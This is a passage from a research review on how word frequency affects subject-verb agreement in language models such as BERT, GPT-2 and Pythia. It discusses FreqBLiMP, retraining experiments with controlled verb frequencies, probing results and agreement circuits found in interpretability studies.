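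| Relative clauses | 88 | 48 | 65 |

The memory raised accuracy on rare words by about 15 points on average and made little difference for common ones, so it narrowed the gap between them without closing it. For rare words, retrieving random sentences with the right structure, such as a relative clause, worked better than retrieving the most similar sentences without it. Searching by word meaning alone mostly failed to help and often made results worse.

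Algayres and colleagues had instead placed a training sentence containing the rare word in front of the test sentence. This improved accuracy on the meaning of the rarest words by about 5 points, but it typically lowered accuracy on inflection and agreement. For syntax, then, examples of the sentence pattern seem more useful than examples of the word. This is compatible with the view that learners work by analogy, provided the analogy is between structures. It doesn't show that an ordinary model makes such comparisons, since the researchers supplied the examples.

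The size of the original gap is harder to interpret. Liu and Kim sorted existing pairs instead of swapping words within the same sentences, so the common and rare groups may differ in difficulty too. Their average also combines subjects, verbs and other words, so it cannot show which of them caused the errors. A model that had learned nothing about the rare words should score around 50% by chance, so the 41% for relative clauses means that something biased the model toward the wrong answer, perhaps an attractor or a more common verb form.

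### BLiMP with rare words

FreqBLiMP, by White and Arase, varies word frequency while keeping the type of sentence constant. White and Arase regenerated all 67 BLiMP tests in three versions with 1,000 pairs each. The nouns, verbs and adjectives were common in the first version (Zipf ratings of 3.5 to 5.5), rare in the second (2.4 to 3.2) and very rare in the third (1.2 to 2.2). For example, one passive sentence with common words is "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene", and one with very rare words is "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman". The researchers tested seven models from four families, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and three versions trained further to follow instructions.

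As expected, rarer words made sentences less probable in every model, but they hardly changed which of the two sentences the models chose. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points in the least affected model, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and by 2.6 points in the most affected, a Gemma model with 31 billion. The larger model lost less accuracy than the smaller one in the Llama family, but more in the Qwen and Gemma families.

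White and Arase used three scoring methods. The first compares the probabilities of the two sentences. The second does the same but puts the statement "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." before each one. The third asks the model whether each sentence is acceptable and compares the probabilities of "Yes". The average loss for very rare words was 1.5 points with the first method and 0.8 with the second. With the third, the loss was between 1.6 and 4.5 points in six of the seven models. The seventh model was close to guessing even with common words, so it evidently could not handle the question format.

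The scoring method mattered more after instruction training. The instruction-trained Gemma model averaged 58.9% when scored by sentence probability and 88.3% when asked directly. Instruction training apparently changes which sentences a model assigns high probability, so sentence probability is no longer a good guide to its grammatical knowledge.

The small average losses conceal large changes in both directions:

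| Accuracy (%) | Sentence probability: common | Very rare | Direct question: common | Very rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passives with "by" | 80.4 | 65.8 | 91.4 | 76.2 |
| Verbs used without an object | 67.3 | 64.6 | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| All argument-structure tests | 74.8 | 70.7 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| Gender of reflexive pronouns | 97.4 | 90.1 | 97.9 | 89.4 |
| All subject-verb agreement tests | 83.4 | 85.8 | 92.0 | 94.4 |
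| Agreement across a relative clause | 66.3 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 87.3 |

Argument structure concerns which other phrases a verb can or must occur with. A model can reliably reject "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman" only if it has learned that "loll" takes no object and so has no passive. The gender test also requires a fact about one word. "Every opa isn't slicing himself" is acceptable and the version with "itself" is not, because "opa" means grandfather.

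Agreement probably improved because rare words remove misleading associations. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the attractor "sergeants" comes just before the verb, and "sergeants have" is a familiar sequence with the wrong verb form. The version with very rare words has "zombis" in that position, and the model is unlikely to know the sequence "zombis have". The typical accuracy loss from an attractor in a relative clause was 24.3 points with common words and 17.1 with very rare ones. White and Arase inferred this explanation from the pattern of results and did not test it separately.

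The widths of the frequency bands may have contributed to the result. The common band spans two Zipf points, so two verb forms within it can differ in frequency by up to a factor of 100, compared with a factor of 10 in the very rare band, which spans one point. If a large imbalance between competing forms causes errors, larger imbalances were possible in the sentences with common words.

#### Checks on the test sentences

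Sentences like these are odd, and some of the lost accuracy might reflect bad test items. Three native English speakers therefore judged 720 pairs from 12 of the tests. On tests where the models had done worse with rarer words, the judges chose the intended sentence in 97.7% of their decisions with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. They also declined to decide more often with very rare words (32.5% of cases, compared with 15.6% for common ones), citing unfamiliar words over half of the time. On tests where the models had been stable, the judges' accuracy stayed at about 98%.

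People and models therefore had trouble with the same kinds of contrast. When White and Arase kept only the pairs for which at least two of the three judges had chosen the intended sentence, the models' loss on the declining tests shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points. Unclear items seem to account for only part of the loss. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three judges and each frequency band contained different sentences.

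Rare words also seldom occur together, so the losses might come from unfamiliar combinations rather than the words themselves. White and Arase looked up combinations of related words in each sentence, such as a verb and its object, in the Corpus of Contemporary American English. The corpus lacked 17.7% of the combinations for common words and 86.3% for very rare words, but average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points over the same range. Within a single test and frequency band, the quarter of pairs with the most familiar combinations scored 2.2 points higher than the quarter with the least familiar. Familiar combinations therefore have an effect, but it is much too small to explain a 15-point loss on passives.

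Finally, the researchers checked whether longer sentences caused the loss, since very rare words split into more tokens and lengthened the average sentence from 9.7 to 14.0 tokens. Length was not the cause, because the average loss grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points when they compared only pairs of similar token length.

### Which word is rare and what the model needs to know about it

These studies conflict most sharply on the largest GPT-2, which both tested. Yu and colleagues found that noun frequency made no difference to the model, while Liu and Kim found a 25-point gap in its agreement accuracy. The model's training was identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the tests. Yu and colleagues varied only the noun that determines the verb's number, and they averaged scores over many verbs, which canceled any fixed preference for one verb form. Liu and Kim's frequency average included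 the verb, which has to match the subject, and their single pairs left such preferences in place.

A rare verb can cause errors in a way that a rare subject cannot, because one of the verb's two forms may be far more common than the other. Wei and colleagues varied the verbs in BERT's training text and found clear frequency effects. Most likely, a rare subject does little harm once the model has seen it a few dozen times, while an uncommon verb form does more. Some of the gap Liu and Kim found between common and rare pairs may also be due to differences in the pairs' difficulty.

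Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such imbalances in *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*. They compared how often the words that differ between the two sentences of each BLiMP pair appear in the training text. In the pair "Grace's piano teachers are known" and "Grace's piano teachers are replied", for example, the first sentence is acceptable and has the more common word. Small models scored up to 13.7 points higher on the third of pairs in which frequency most favored the acceptable sentence than on the third in which it most favored the unacceptable one. FreqBLiMP limits such imbalances by drawing the words of both sentences from one frequency band, which helps explain why its average losses are so small.

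The researchers also found a way to reduce the bias. They trained the model to put half the probability on the correct token and spread the rest over other tokens, with larger shares for those that serve as the same parts of speech, so rare verbs also receive some probability whenever a common verb occurs. The bias fell from 9.8 points to practically zero, and overall accuracy on BLiMP rose slightly, from 71.4% to 72.1%. But spreading that half equally among all tokens cut the bias to 2.7 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on grammatical information. These models learned from only 10 million words, and nobody has yet shown that the method works at a larger scale.

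What counts as rare also differs greatly between the studies. A word at the middle of FreqBLiMP's very rare band has a Zipf rating of 1.85, or about one occurrence per 14 million words. It would appear about seven times in the 100-million-word BabyLM text and about 70,000 times in a trillion words, which is less training text than many current models receive. FreqBLiMP's rarest words may therefore appear more often in a large model's training text than some fairly common nouns do in the small models' text. With that much exposure, it is unsurprising that agreement holds up, but the losses on passives and gender are more striking.

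Those losses make more sense if we consider whether a word's form carries the information the model needs. English usually marks number on the word itself, as in "strategist" and "strategists", so a model that recognizes the ending can apply what it has learned from thousands of other nouns. Even many rare irregular plurals are recognizable, because they often contain a common one, as "laymen" contains "men". But the form of "loll" does not show that it takes no object, or the form of "opa" that it refers to a man. The model has to learn these facts from sentences containing those words, and many such sentences leave them unclear. In Wilcox and colleagues' experiments, models tended to assume that an unfamiliar verb could take an object. A model that assumes this about "loll" will accept it in the passive.

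However, models can handle agreement without visible endings. Transformer-XL treats each word as a single unit and has no access to the "-s", yet it showed no effect of noun frequency either. With enough sentences, a model can learn a noun's number from context alone, as GPT-2 and BERT did with "wuz". Endings matter most for very rare words, where the character model had its clearest advantage.

This pattern fits the account that models have general rules but sometimes misclassify words, since a visible ending makes misclassification less likely. It fits the graded-pattern account about equally well, since models can learn the plural "-s" from thousands of different nouns, whereas they can learn the restrictions on "loll" only from sentences that contain it. Neither account readily explains Yu and colleagues' most puzzling result, the consistent differences between nouns that were all common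 enough for the models to have learned them.

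## Retraining BERT with controlled verb frequencies

Uncommon verb forms seem to cause more agreement errors than uncommon subjects do. The best evidence on verbs comes from Wei and colleagues, who trained BERT from scratch many times on versions of Wikipedia in which they set the frequencies of 60 verbs. Their experiments separate two effects that are hard to tell apart in ordinary text. In an absolute frequency effect, BERT makes errors on a verb because it has seen the verb too few times. In a relative frequency effect, BERT makes errors on a verb form because the competing form is much more common, even if BERT has seen both forms often.

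Wei and colleagues trained their own version of BERT on Wikipedia alone, about 2.3 billion tokens, because part of the original's training text is no longer public. Their version did nearly as well as the original on most standard tests of language understanding. Training their own model also let them give each verb form a single token, which they needed because BERT fills a blank with one token at a time.

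### Errors before any change to the training text

The researchers first tested a BERT trained on unaltered text. They used 23,298 natural sentences from the 2016 agreement study by Linzen and colleagues, and a set of nonce sentences made from 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 frames. One frame was "the [noun] of chaperones [verb] a long history". Putting every noun and verb into every frame, in the singular and the plural, gave 7,526,400 sentences (2 × 200 × 336 × 56).

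The researchers examined 600 Wikipedia sentences as possible frames and rejected 544, most often because something besides the subject revealed the subject's number, as "thinks" does in "who thinks roses are red". One of the researchers then took the test on 154 of the finished sentences and chose the right verb form in 153.

BERT got the verb form wrong in 3.2% of the natural sentences and 16.8% of the nonce ones. Its error rate did not rise steadily with the amount of material between subject and verb. The rate was 15.2% for nonce frames with one distracting phrase in that position and 13.0% for those with four.

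Wei and colleagues next asked whether BERT was merely recalling word pairs. They called a subject and verb "seen" if the two had occurred together in at least one training sentence, and they compared BERT with two simple lookup methods:

| Error rate (%) | Natural, seen | Natural, unseen | Nonce, seen | Nonce, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more common verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
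| Choose the form that occurred more often with the subject | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

The second lookup method can do no better than chance on new pairs, but BERT did only slightly worse on them than on familiar ones. Even that small drop may have little to do with the pairs being new, because words that have never appeared together in a sentence tend to be rare.

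The frequencies of the verb forms mattered far more. BERT made errors in 2.2% of the nonce sentences when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, and in 62.5% when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common. "Combat" occurs 102 times as often as "combats" in the training text, and BERT made errors in 79.6% of the sentences that required "combats". "Long" occurs 490 times as often as "longs", and BERT made errors in 98.5% of the sentences that required "longs" and in none that required "long".

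The subject still influenced which verb form BERT chose. Each verb appeared equally often with singular and plural subjects in the test sentences, so always choosing the more common form would give a 50% error rate on these lopsided verbs. BERT's average error rate on them works out at about 32%.

The plural form of an English verb is usually more common than the singular because it is also the infinitive ("to avoid"), the imperative, the form that follows "I" and "you", and often a noun. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) gives counts for 16 verbs in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. "Avoid" occurs 19.2 million times and "avoids" 0.9 million. For every verb except "be", the plural form was 2 to 22 times as common as the singular. In ordinary writing, a bias toward the more common form will therefore mostly cause errors after singular subjects.

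These results are only correlations, and they mix absolute with relative frequency. Across the 672 verb forms in the nonce set, each measure accounted for 36% of the variation in the other. The verbs with the most lopsided frequencies are also unusual. "Long" is nearly always an adjective and "combat" is frequently a noun, so their counts are a poor measure of how often BERT saw them as verbs.

### Changing how often BERT sees a verb

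For the retraining experiments, Wei and colleagues chose 60 verbs whose singular and plural forms each occurred at least 10,000 times in Wikipedia. These included "announce", "prefer", "translate" and "threaten", which are almost always used as verbs. The researchers then controlled how many sentences contained these verbs.

In the first experiment, they kept the two forms equally common and varied how many times each occurred: 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000. The sentences they put back made up less than 1% of the training text, and the models trained with the most and the fewest of them predicted hidden words almost equally well overall (59.96% and 59.91% correct).

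| Occurrences of each form | Errors on unseen pairs (%) | Errors on seen pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1 | 63.4 |
| 3 | 48.9 | 54.8 |
| 10 | 45.1 | 43.7 |
| 30 | 30.8 | 29.6 |
| 100 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| 300 | 22.8 | 22.1 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| 3,000 | 16.9 | 16.3 |
| 10,000 | 14.5 | 15.4 |

These are error rates on nonce sentences. BERT was guessing when a verb had occurred only one or three times in training. The high figure at the top of the last column comes from only 672 sentences. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 occurrences, and each further tenfold increase lowered the error rate by a few more points. In their summary for Google, Wei and Garrette say BERT needs about 100 occurrences.

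That is a lot of examples for a fact that one sentence can establish. Yu and colleagues needed only five sentences to teach BERT whether an invented noun was singular or plural, but they trained the model further on just those five. In the retraining experiments, the sentences with a given verb were scattered through billions of tokens of other text. BERT also learns to predict only the tokens that the training procedure hides, about 15% of them, so it rarely has to predict a verb that occurs ten times.

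In the table, seen and unseen subject-verb pairs differ by less than three points when the verb occurs at least ten times in the training data, and unseen pairs do slightly better at 1,000 and 10,000 occurrences. The advantage of seen pairs in the unaltered model therefore seems to come mostly from how frequent their verbs are, rather than from the subject and verb having appeared together in training.

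### Changing the balance between a verb's two forms

The second experiment fixed the absolute frequency of one form of each verb and varied the frequency of the other. Wei and colleagues divided the 60 verbs into two groups of 30. In the first group, they held the plural form constant and varied the singular. In the second, they did the reverse, so that neither singular nor plural forms became more common overall. The constant form occurred 100 times in the training data for one series of models and 1,000 times for another. The varied form occurred between 1 and 10,000 times.

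Suppose "announce" was in the first group and occurred 100 times in every model's training data. "Announces" occurred once in one model's data, 100 times in another's, and 10,000 times in another's. The ratio of "announce" to "announces" then ranged from 100:1 to 1:100.

As "announces" became more common, the error rate on "announces" fell, but the error rate on "announce" rose even though its frequency stayed constant. The same happened when the constant form was held at 1,000. Absolute frequency is therefore not the only factor, since a competing form can cause errors on a verb form without making it rarer.

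The distinction matters for models trained on much more text. More text raises the count of every word, so a model will eventually have seen nearly every verb 100 times, but it doesn't change the ratio between a verb's two forms. "Avoids" occurs almost 900,000 times in The Pile, which is enough to learn that it is singular, but it is still 22 times rarer than "avoid".

Competition between forms affects other models too. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* reports a frequency bias of up to 13.7 points on BLiMP in three standard models with different designs (OPT-125M, RoBERTa-base and T5-base), although this evidence is correlational. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) describes a controlled change of relative frequency in GPT-2, but for the choice between "gave the book to Ann" and "gave Ann the book" rather than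 for agreement.

### Reading grammatical number from BERT's representations

Wei and colleagues then used probes to find out where the errors came from. If BERT has an agreement rule and sometimes misclassifies words, its agreement errors should not outnumber its misclassifications.

The subject probe tested whether BERT had identified the correct number for the verb, singular or plural. The researchers hid the verb and trained the probe to predict its number from BERT's internal representation at the blank. The probe could succeed only if BERT had identified both the subject and its number. The researchers trained the probe on 150 of the nouns and 50 of the frames, then tested it on the others.

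The verb probe tested whether BERT represents "announces" as singular and "announce" as plural. The researchers hid the noun and left the verb visible, so that only the verb could indicate grammatical number. They trained the probe on verbs outside the set of 60 and tested it on those 60.

In the models with balanced forms, the verb probe made many errors when the verbs were rare and few when they were common. The subject probe's error rate stayed the same across verb frequencies, as expected, since the nouns were unchanged. The sum of the two rates was close to BERT's actual rate of agreement errors at each frequency.

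Strictly, the two rates should not simply add up. If BERT misreads the subject with probability a and the verb with probability b, and the two mistakes are independent, then applying the rule produces an error with probability

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab

because two mistakes cancel. A model that takes a singular subject for plural and "announces" for a plural verb will put them together correctly. When BERT knows nothing about a verb, b is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.5 whatever a is, which matches the guessing in the first rows of the table. When both rates are low, the correction is small.

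For verbs with unbalanced forms, by contrast, BERT's agreement errors rose steeply as the competing form became more common, but the verb probe's error rate stayed flat. BERT's representation of "announce" still marked it as plural, but BERT filled the blank with "announces". Misclassified verbs can therefore explain the effect of absolute frequency but not the effect of relative frequency.

A probe can find information in a model's representations that the model doesn't use. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested whether BERT uses the information about grammatical number that probes find. They trained a linear probe for number, removed the direction it relied on from BERT's representations, and repeated this until no linear probe could find number. BERT's accuracy on the 2016 agreement sentences dropped roughly in line with the amount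 of information removed. BERT therefore does use this information, at least in ordinary sentences.

The verb probe reads number from a visible verb, but in the agreement test BERT has to predict the verb without seeing it, so the probe may be measuring something the test does not involve. However, Lasri and colleagues found that from the sixth of its twelve layers onward, BERT encodes the number of a visible verb and the number required at a blank in much the same way, which makes the probe more relevant to the test. BERT encodes number separately for nouns, and removing the verbs' version of number from a noun did no harm.

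A second weakness is that Wei and colleagues compared average error rates model by model. Their explanation of the absolute effect would be stronger if the verbs the probe misclassified were also the ones on which BERT made agreement errors.

### A rule overridden or no rule at all

Wei and colleagues leave open whether BERT has an agreement rule that frequency overrides. BERT may instead have only a collection of tendencies that usually favor the right form but fail when one form is very common.

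The probes show that BERT can tell singular from plural in subjects and verbs, which it would need to do to apply the agreement rule, but they don't show whether it applies the rule.

A better test would look at how far the subject shifts BERT's preference. Suppose BERT's preference for "combats" over "combat", measured as a difference in log-probability, is the sum of two parts:

preference = effect of the subject + fixed preference for one form

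If BERT has an intact rule, changing the subject from plural to singular should raise this figure by about the same amount for every verb, and a difference in frequency between the verb's forms should change only the fixed part. If BERT has no rule, the subject's effect should vary from verb to verb and perhaps disappear when one form is much more frequent than the other. The score that Yu and colleagues used for nouns measures this effect and cancels the fixed part. Applying it to the retrained models would be a natural next step.

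As the competing form became more common, errors on the two forms moved in opposite directions, which already suggests a fixed preference. If BERT had simply failed to identify the verb's number, it would have made more errors on both forms.

### An illustration with Bayes' rule

A small calculation shows how a model could have the rule and still make such errors. It is an invented illustration and does not come from Wei and colleagues. Suppose a learner knows that "combats" goes with singular subjects and "combat" with plural ones, but its reading of the subject is wrong 1% of the time. In its experience, then, 99% of the uses of "combats" come with a singular subject, and so do 1% of the uses of "combat". Bayes' rule says how to combine this with the frequencies of the two forms:

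P(combats | singular) / P(combat | singular) = [P(combats) / P(combat)] × [P(singular | combats) / P(singular | combat)]

The last fraction is 0.99 / 0.01, so a singular subject favors "combats" by 99 to 1. If the two forms are equally common, the learner gives the correct form 99% of the probability. If "combats" is ten times rarer than the other form, the odds fall to 9.9 to 1, and its probability falls to about 91%. If it is 100 times rarer, the odds fall to 0.99 to 1, because the frequency disadvantage almost cancels the evidence from the subject.

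The outcome depends heavily on how reliably the learner reads the subject:

| Right form compared with competitor | Probability of right form if 1% of subjects are misread | If 10% are misread |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 99% | 90% |
| 10 times rarer | 91% | 47% |
| 100 times rarer | 50% | 8% |

The learner has the same rule in every cell of the table, but it would pass a minimal-pair test only in cells where the figure is above 50%. It would therefore appear to know agreement perfectly for some verbs and not at all for others.

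Real sentences differ in how clearly they show the subject's number, so a model that weighed this evidence against verb frequency would fail gradually more often as the imbalance between the verb's forms grew. BERT's errors follow this pattern. They also suggest that BERT gets fairly weak evidence from nonce subjects. If it does combine frequency and evidence in this way, then in more than half of the sentences where the correct form was at least 16 times rarer than the wrong one, the evidence from the subject was too weak to outweigh the difference in frequency.

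### Whether a frequency bias counts against a rule

In their summary, Wei and Garrette go further than the original paper and conclude that BERT treats agreement as one preference among others, without understanding that it is a rule that must be followed. This is a fair description of BERT's output. The rule as linguists state it has no exception for very common words, and the researcher who took the test made one error in 154 sentences and attributed it to carelessness.

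The conclusion is harder to defend as a claim about what BERT has learned. A language model outputs probabilities, so any rule it has can show up only as an influence on those probabilities, alongside everything else that makes a word likely. In the illustration, leaning toward the common form is the best guess for a learner that sometimes misreads the subject. Wei and colleagues took their predictions about frequency from a 2015 review of research on children by Ambridge and others, who argue that common forms prevent errors when they are correct and cause errors when they are not. Nobody concludes from these effects in children that English speakers never acquire agreement.

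The defense works only if the uncertainty lies in the model's reading of the sentence, because writers' mistakes would not produce the same effect. Someone who uses the wrong form after one singular subject in a hundred does so however common "combat" is as a noun or an infinitive. "Combats" would still appear in 99% of such cases, and a model that read every sentence correctly would have no reason to favor "combat". A model that relies on overall word counts has either misjudged the subject or failed to recognize that the blank needs a finite verb and that the thousands of uses of "to combat" are therefore irrelevant.

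The relative frequency effect is less of a problem for the noisy-observations account than it first appears, because a learner with noisy observations should use frequency, most of all when the sentence is hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues instead treat the effect as unexplained by the account and closer to what an item-specific learner would do. The account still has to explain the size of the effect. BERT reads most subjects correctly, so it should rarely need to rely on frequency as heavily as it did with "longs".

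### Where frequency enters the prediction

Studies of the internal workings of models offer some support for the idea of a rule with a separate frequency preference. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, examined the last step in BERT and GPT-2, which turns the model's internal representation into probabilities for words. Before comparing the representation with each word, the model adds a constant list of numbers, called a bias, that is the same for every sentence. In simplified form, the score of a word is

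score(word) = h · w + b · w

where h is the part of the representation that depends on the sentence, w is the list of numbers that represents the word, and b is the bias. The first term depends on the sentence. The second is a fixed bonus for each word, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that it is larger for common words. Frequency was almost absent from h in BERT: the sentence-dependent part was nearly at right angles to the bias.

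The bias has the same form as a fixed preference added to the effect of the subject. Removing it made rare words more probable and common ones less so. The mismatch between average predictions and actual word frequencies rose from 0.20 to 0.39 in the base version of BERT and from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2. In the largest GPT-2 it rose only from 0.14 to 0.17, so larger models must represent frequency mainly elsewhere. Kobayashi and colleagues did not test agreement. Repeating the agreement test on verbs like "combats" with the bias removed would show how many of the errors the bias causes.

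The influence of word frequency also depends on a model's confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that less confident predictions are closer to the overall frequencies of words, and identifies individual neurons that shift predictions toward those frequencies. Nonce sentences give a model few clues about what comes next, which may be partly why BERT's error rate was five times as high on them as on natural sentences.

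Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, looked for the agreement rule itself, mainly in Pythia-70M, a small open model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal representation into a short list of active features, to find features that occur on plural nouns. Removing these features from a plural subject made the model switch to singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject tended to make it switch to plural ones. Features for the singular had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. Two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, gave similar results.

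Solinsky and Pakhomov measured the effect over 367 verbs at once. After "The dogs that the cat sees", the model gave the incorrect "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005. Such errors were common among verbs with a low probability in the context and did not occur among those with a high probability. Wei and colleagues likewise found that BERT made more errors when its predictions were less confident.

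Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced subject-verb agreement in the larger Pythia-1B to a very small part of the network. Ten neurons respond to plural subjects. One attention head, a component that copies information from one word's position to another's, carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Eight more neurons there raise or lower the probabilities of singular and plural forms. When the researchers gave these parts the values they would have had for a subject of the other number, the model's preference between verb forms moved 83% of the way to its preference for that subject.

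They found this circuit using only six verb forms, such as "is" and "have", but it worked equally well for 36 other verbs, where the figure was 85%. This result is hard to explain if Pythia-1B learns agreement separately for each verb, which suggests that the model has something like a general rule.

However, the rule is weaker for some verbs than for others. With the original verb forms, the right form had an average log-probability advantage of 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1. With the 36 less common verbs, the advantage was 2.19, or about 9 to 1. If the model weighed raw frequencies as in the illustration above, a competing form more than nine times as common would outweigh evidence of that strength. Yao and colleagues did not examine verbs with badly unbalanced forms, and neither they nor Solinsky and Pakhomov changed the training text. Their results make an overridden rule the more likely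 explanation for models like Pythia, but they do not show what happened inside BERT when it chose "combat".

### How far the results extend

Nobody seems to have repeated Wei and colleagues' retraining. Liu and Kim cite it but did not manipulate word frequencies in the training data. The results therefore come from one architecture, BERT, at one size, with one training run for each setting. Runs that differ only in their random starting point can vary considerably. Early in training, ten such versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model scored between 88.5% and 100% on Yao and colleagues' agreement test. The drop in the error rate from 45% to 24% between 10 and 100 occurrences is too large to be due to this kind of variation, but differences of a point or two between seen and unseen pairs could be.

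English is also an unusual test case because its verbs, apart from "be", have only two present-tense forms. One of them is also the infinitive, which is why that form is so often the more frequent of the two. In a language with a separate infinitive and a different ending for each person, a verb's occurrences would be spread over more forms, and there would be several wrong forms to choose from instead of one.

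Finally, every verb form in the experiments was a single token, but current models often split the rarer form of a verb and keep the common one whole. Pythia's vocabulary, for example, has a single token for "uphold" but splits "upholds" into "up" and "holds". *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), which tests agreement in many languages, reports that models are more likely to choose wrongly when the correct form splits into more tokens than the incorrect one. Splitting could therefore put rare forms at a further disadvantage. Algayres and colleagues found that smaller pieces helped their models with agreement, but splitting "upholds" into "up" and "holds" does not separate the ending "-s" from the rest of the verb.

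## Whether agreement extends to unfamiliar word combinations

In Wei and colleagues' tests, BERT got agreement right almost as often for subjects and verbs that had never appeared in the same training sentence as for familiar pairs, so it cannot have relied on memorized pairs. But the rest of each test sentence came from Wikipedia, and BERT had seen both words in many other sentences. Other researchers have tested stranger combinations, including sentences made entirely of random words and sentences with invented nouns.

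### Verbs the model does not expect

Early agreement tests used a handful of hand-picked verbs, such as "like", "hate" and "love". Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, pointed out that a good score on these could mean two things. The model might be able to put any verb into the right form. Or it might manage this only for verbs it would normally use in that sentence, which is enough to write grammatical text. They proposed a separate score for each ability:

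equally weighted score = proportion of verbs for which P(right form) > P(wrong form)

model-weighted score = Σ P(right form) / Σ [P(right form) + P(wrong form)]

Both scores cover a long list of verbs. Equal weighting counts every verb the same, even one that would be odd in the sentence, while model weighting counts verbs in proportion to the probability the model gives them. Suppose a model prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but also prefers "exists" to "exist". The model scores 100% on a test that uses only the verb "be", but 50% under equal weighting. If the model gives "are" and "exist" together 70% of the four forms' total probability, its model-weighted score is 70%.

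Newman and colleagues collected 3,562 verbs and kept those whose two forms were both single tokens, which left between 980 and 1,265 depending on the model. They tested two versions of BERT, its successor RoBERTa and the largest GPT-2. These are some of the scores for one BERT model and GPT-2:

| Score (%) | BERT: hand-picked verbs | BERT: equally weighted | BERT: model-weighted | GPT-2: hand-picked verbs | GPT-2: equally weighted | GPT-2: model-weighted |
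|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb next to its subject | 100 | 94 | 99 | 100 | 86 | 90 |
| Verb in a clause after "knows" or similar | 89 | 67 | 92 | 89 | 65 | 96 |
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | 93 | 83 | 91 | 96 | 76 | 84 |
| Verb after an object relative clause | 91 | 88 | 91 | 99 | 89 | 95 |
| BLiMP agreement sentences | 90 | 73 | 81 | 91 | 75 | 82 |

The hand-picked verbs made the models look better than they were. The model-weighted score is not directly comparable with the other two because it measures probability instead of counting correct choices. It does show that the models gave most of the probability to correct forms.

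The models did worst on the verbs to which they gave the lowest probabilities, with scores dropping by up to 40%. In sentences with an object relative clause, BERT's equally weighted score was over 94% for the verbs that made up the top 90% of its probability and under 80% for those in the bottom 0.001%. Some of this difference follows from how the researchers sorted the verbs. A verb counts as likely when the model gives one of its forms a high probability, and if the model has learned anything about agreement, that will usually be the right form.

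An unexpected verb is also not necessarily rare. For the blank in "The pilots that the executive _ are tall", BERT's top prediction was "pilots", an uncommon verb in the correct form. Yet it ranked "like" above the correct "likes". "Like" is far more common than "likes" because it is also a preposition, so this error may have more to do with the difference in frequency than with how well the verb suits the sentence. Newman and colleagues did not separate these explanations. They note that some of GPT-2's apparent errors may be correct, because it predicts from only the words before the verb. For example, "experience" after "The officer" could be a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming".

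### Sentences without meaning

In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) compared three sets of sentences for each of nine sentence patterns. They took sensible sentences from an earlier test, took others from the Wikipedia text on which BERT was trained, and made nonce sentences by replacing every content word to remove the meaning. Any noun between the subject and verb differed from the subject in number.

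BERT lost little accuracy on nonce sentences without an attractor, even fairly complex ones like "The rhyme that the elders need happens". Its accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing when a single attractor came between subject and verb, as in "The gift in the origins reflects".

BERT also did badly on sentences like "The prisons insist the surprise happens", but in this case the cause was ambiguity. After "The boy knows the girls", a reader may take "the girls" as the object of "knows" and not expect another verb. When the researchers inserted "that" after the first verb, BERT succeeded. The same ambiguity probably explains why Newman and colleagues' equally weighted scores were lowest for this pattern.

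Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau then replaced one word at a time in the Wikipedia sentences. Replacing the subject or the attractor made little difference. Replacing the verb or the words just before it lowered BERT's scores the most, even when the preceding words belonged to a different clause and had no bearing on agreement. BERT also often scored higher on the Wikipedia sentences than on sensible sentences it had not seen. They concluded that BERT relies on various shortcuts, many tied to particular words, and that it may have memorized some of the sequences.

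Near-chance accuracy means an error rate near 50%, much worse than the 15.2% that Wei and colleagues found for nonce sentences with one distracting phrase. The most likely reason is that Wei and colleagues replaced only the subject and verb, leaving natural text around the verb, where BERT seems to need it most. Mistakes in the near-chance study's test sentences may also have contributed. Two of the nine nonce examples it prints contain mistakes: one marks "flows" as correct after the plural subject "bombings", and the other contains "the cage examine". These mistakes may be only in the printed list, but if the test itself had many such items, they would push accuracy toward 50%. The study also had no human participants for comparison, and Gulordava and colleagues had found that people make more errors on nonce sentences too.

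Both studies tested models from 2018 and 2019, and later evidence is more favorable. In FreqBLiMP, seven newer models did slightly better on agreement with very rare words, even though most of the word combinations were missing from a large collection of English. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* also tested whether the small agreement circuit in Pythia-1B works for nouns that were not used to find it. Switching the circuit between singular and plural moved the model's verb preference 82% of the way with 13 new nouns and 83% with the original ones.

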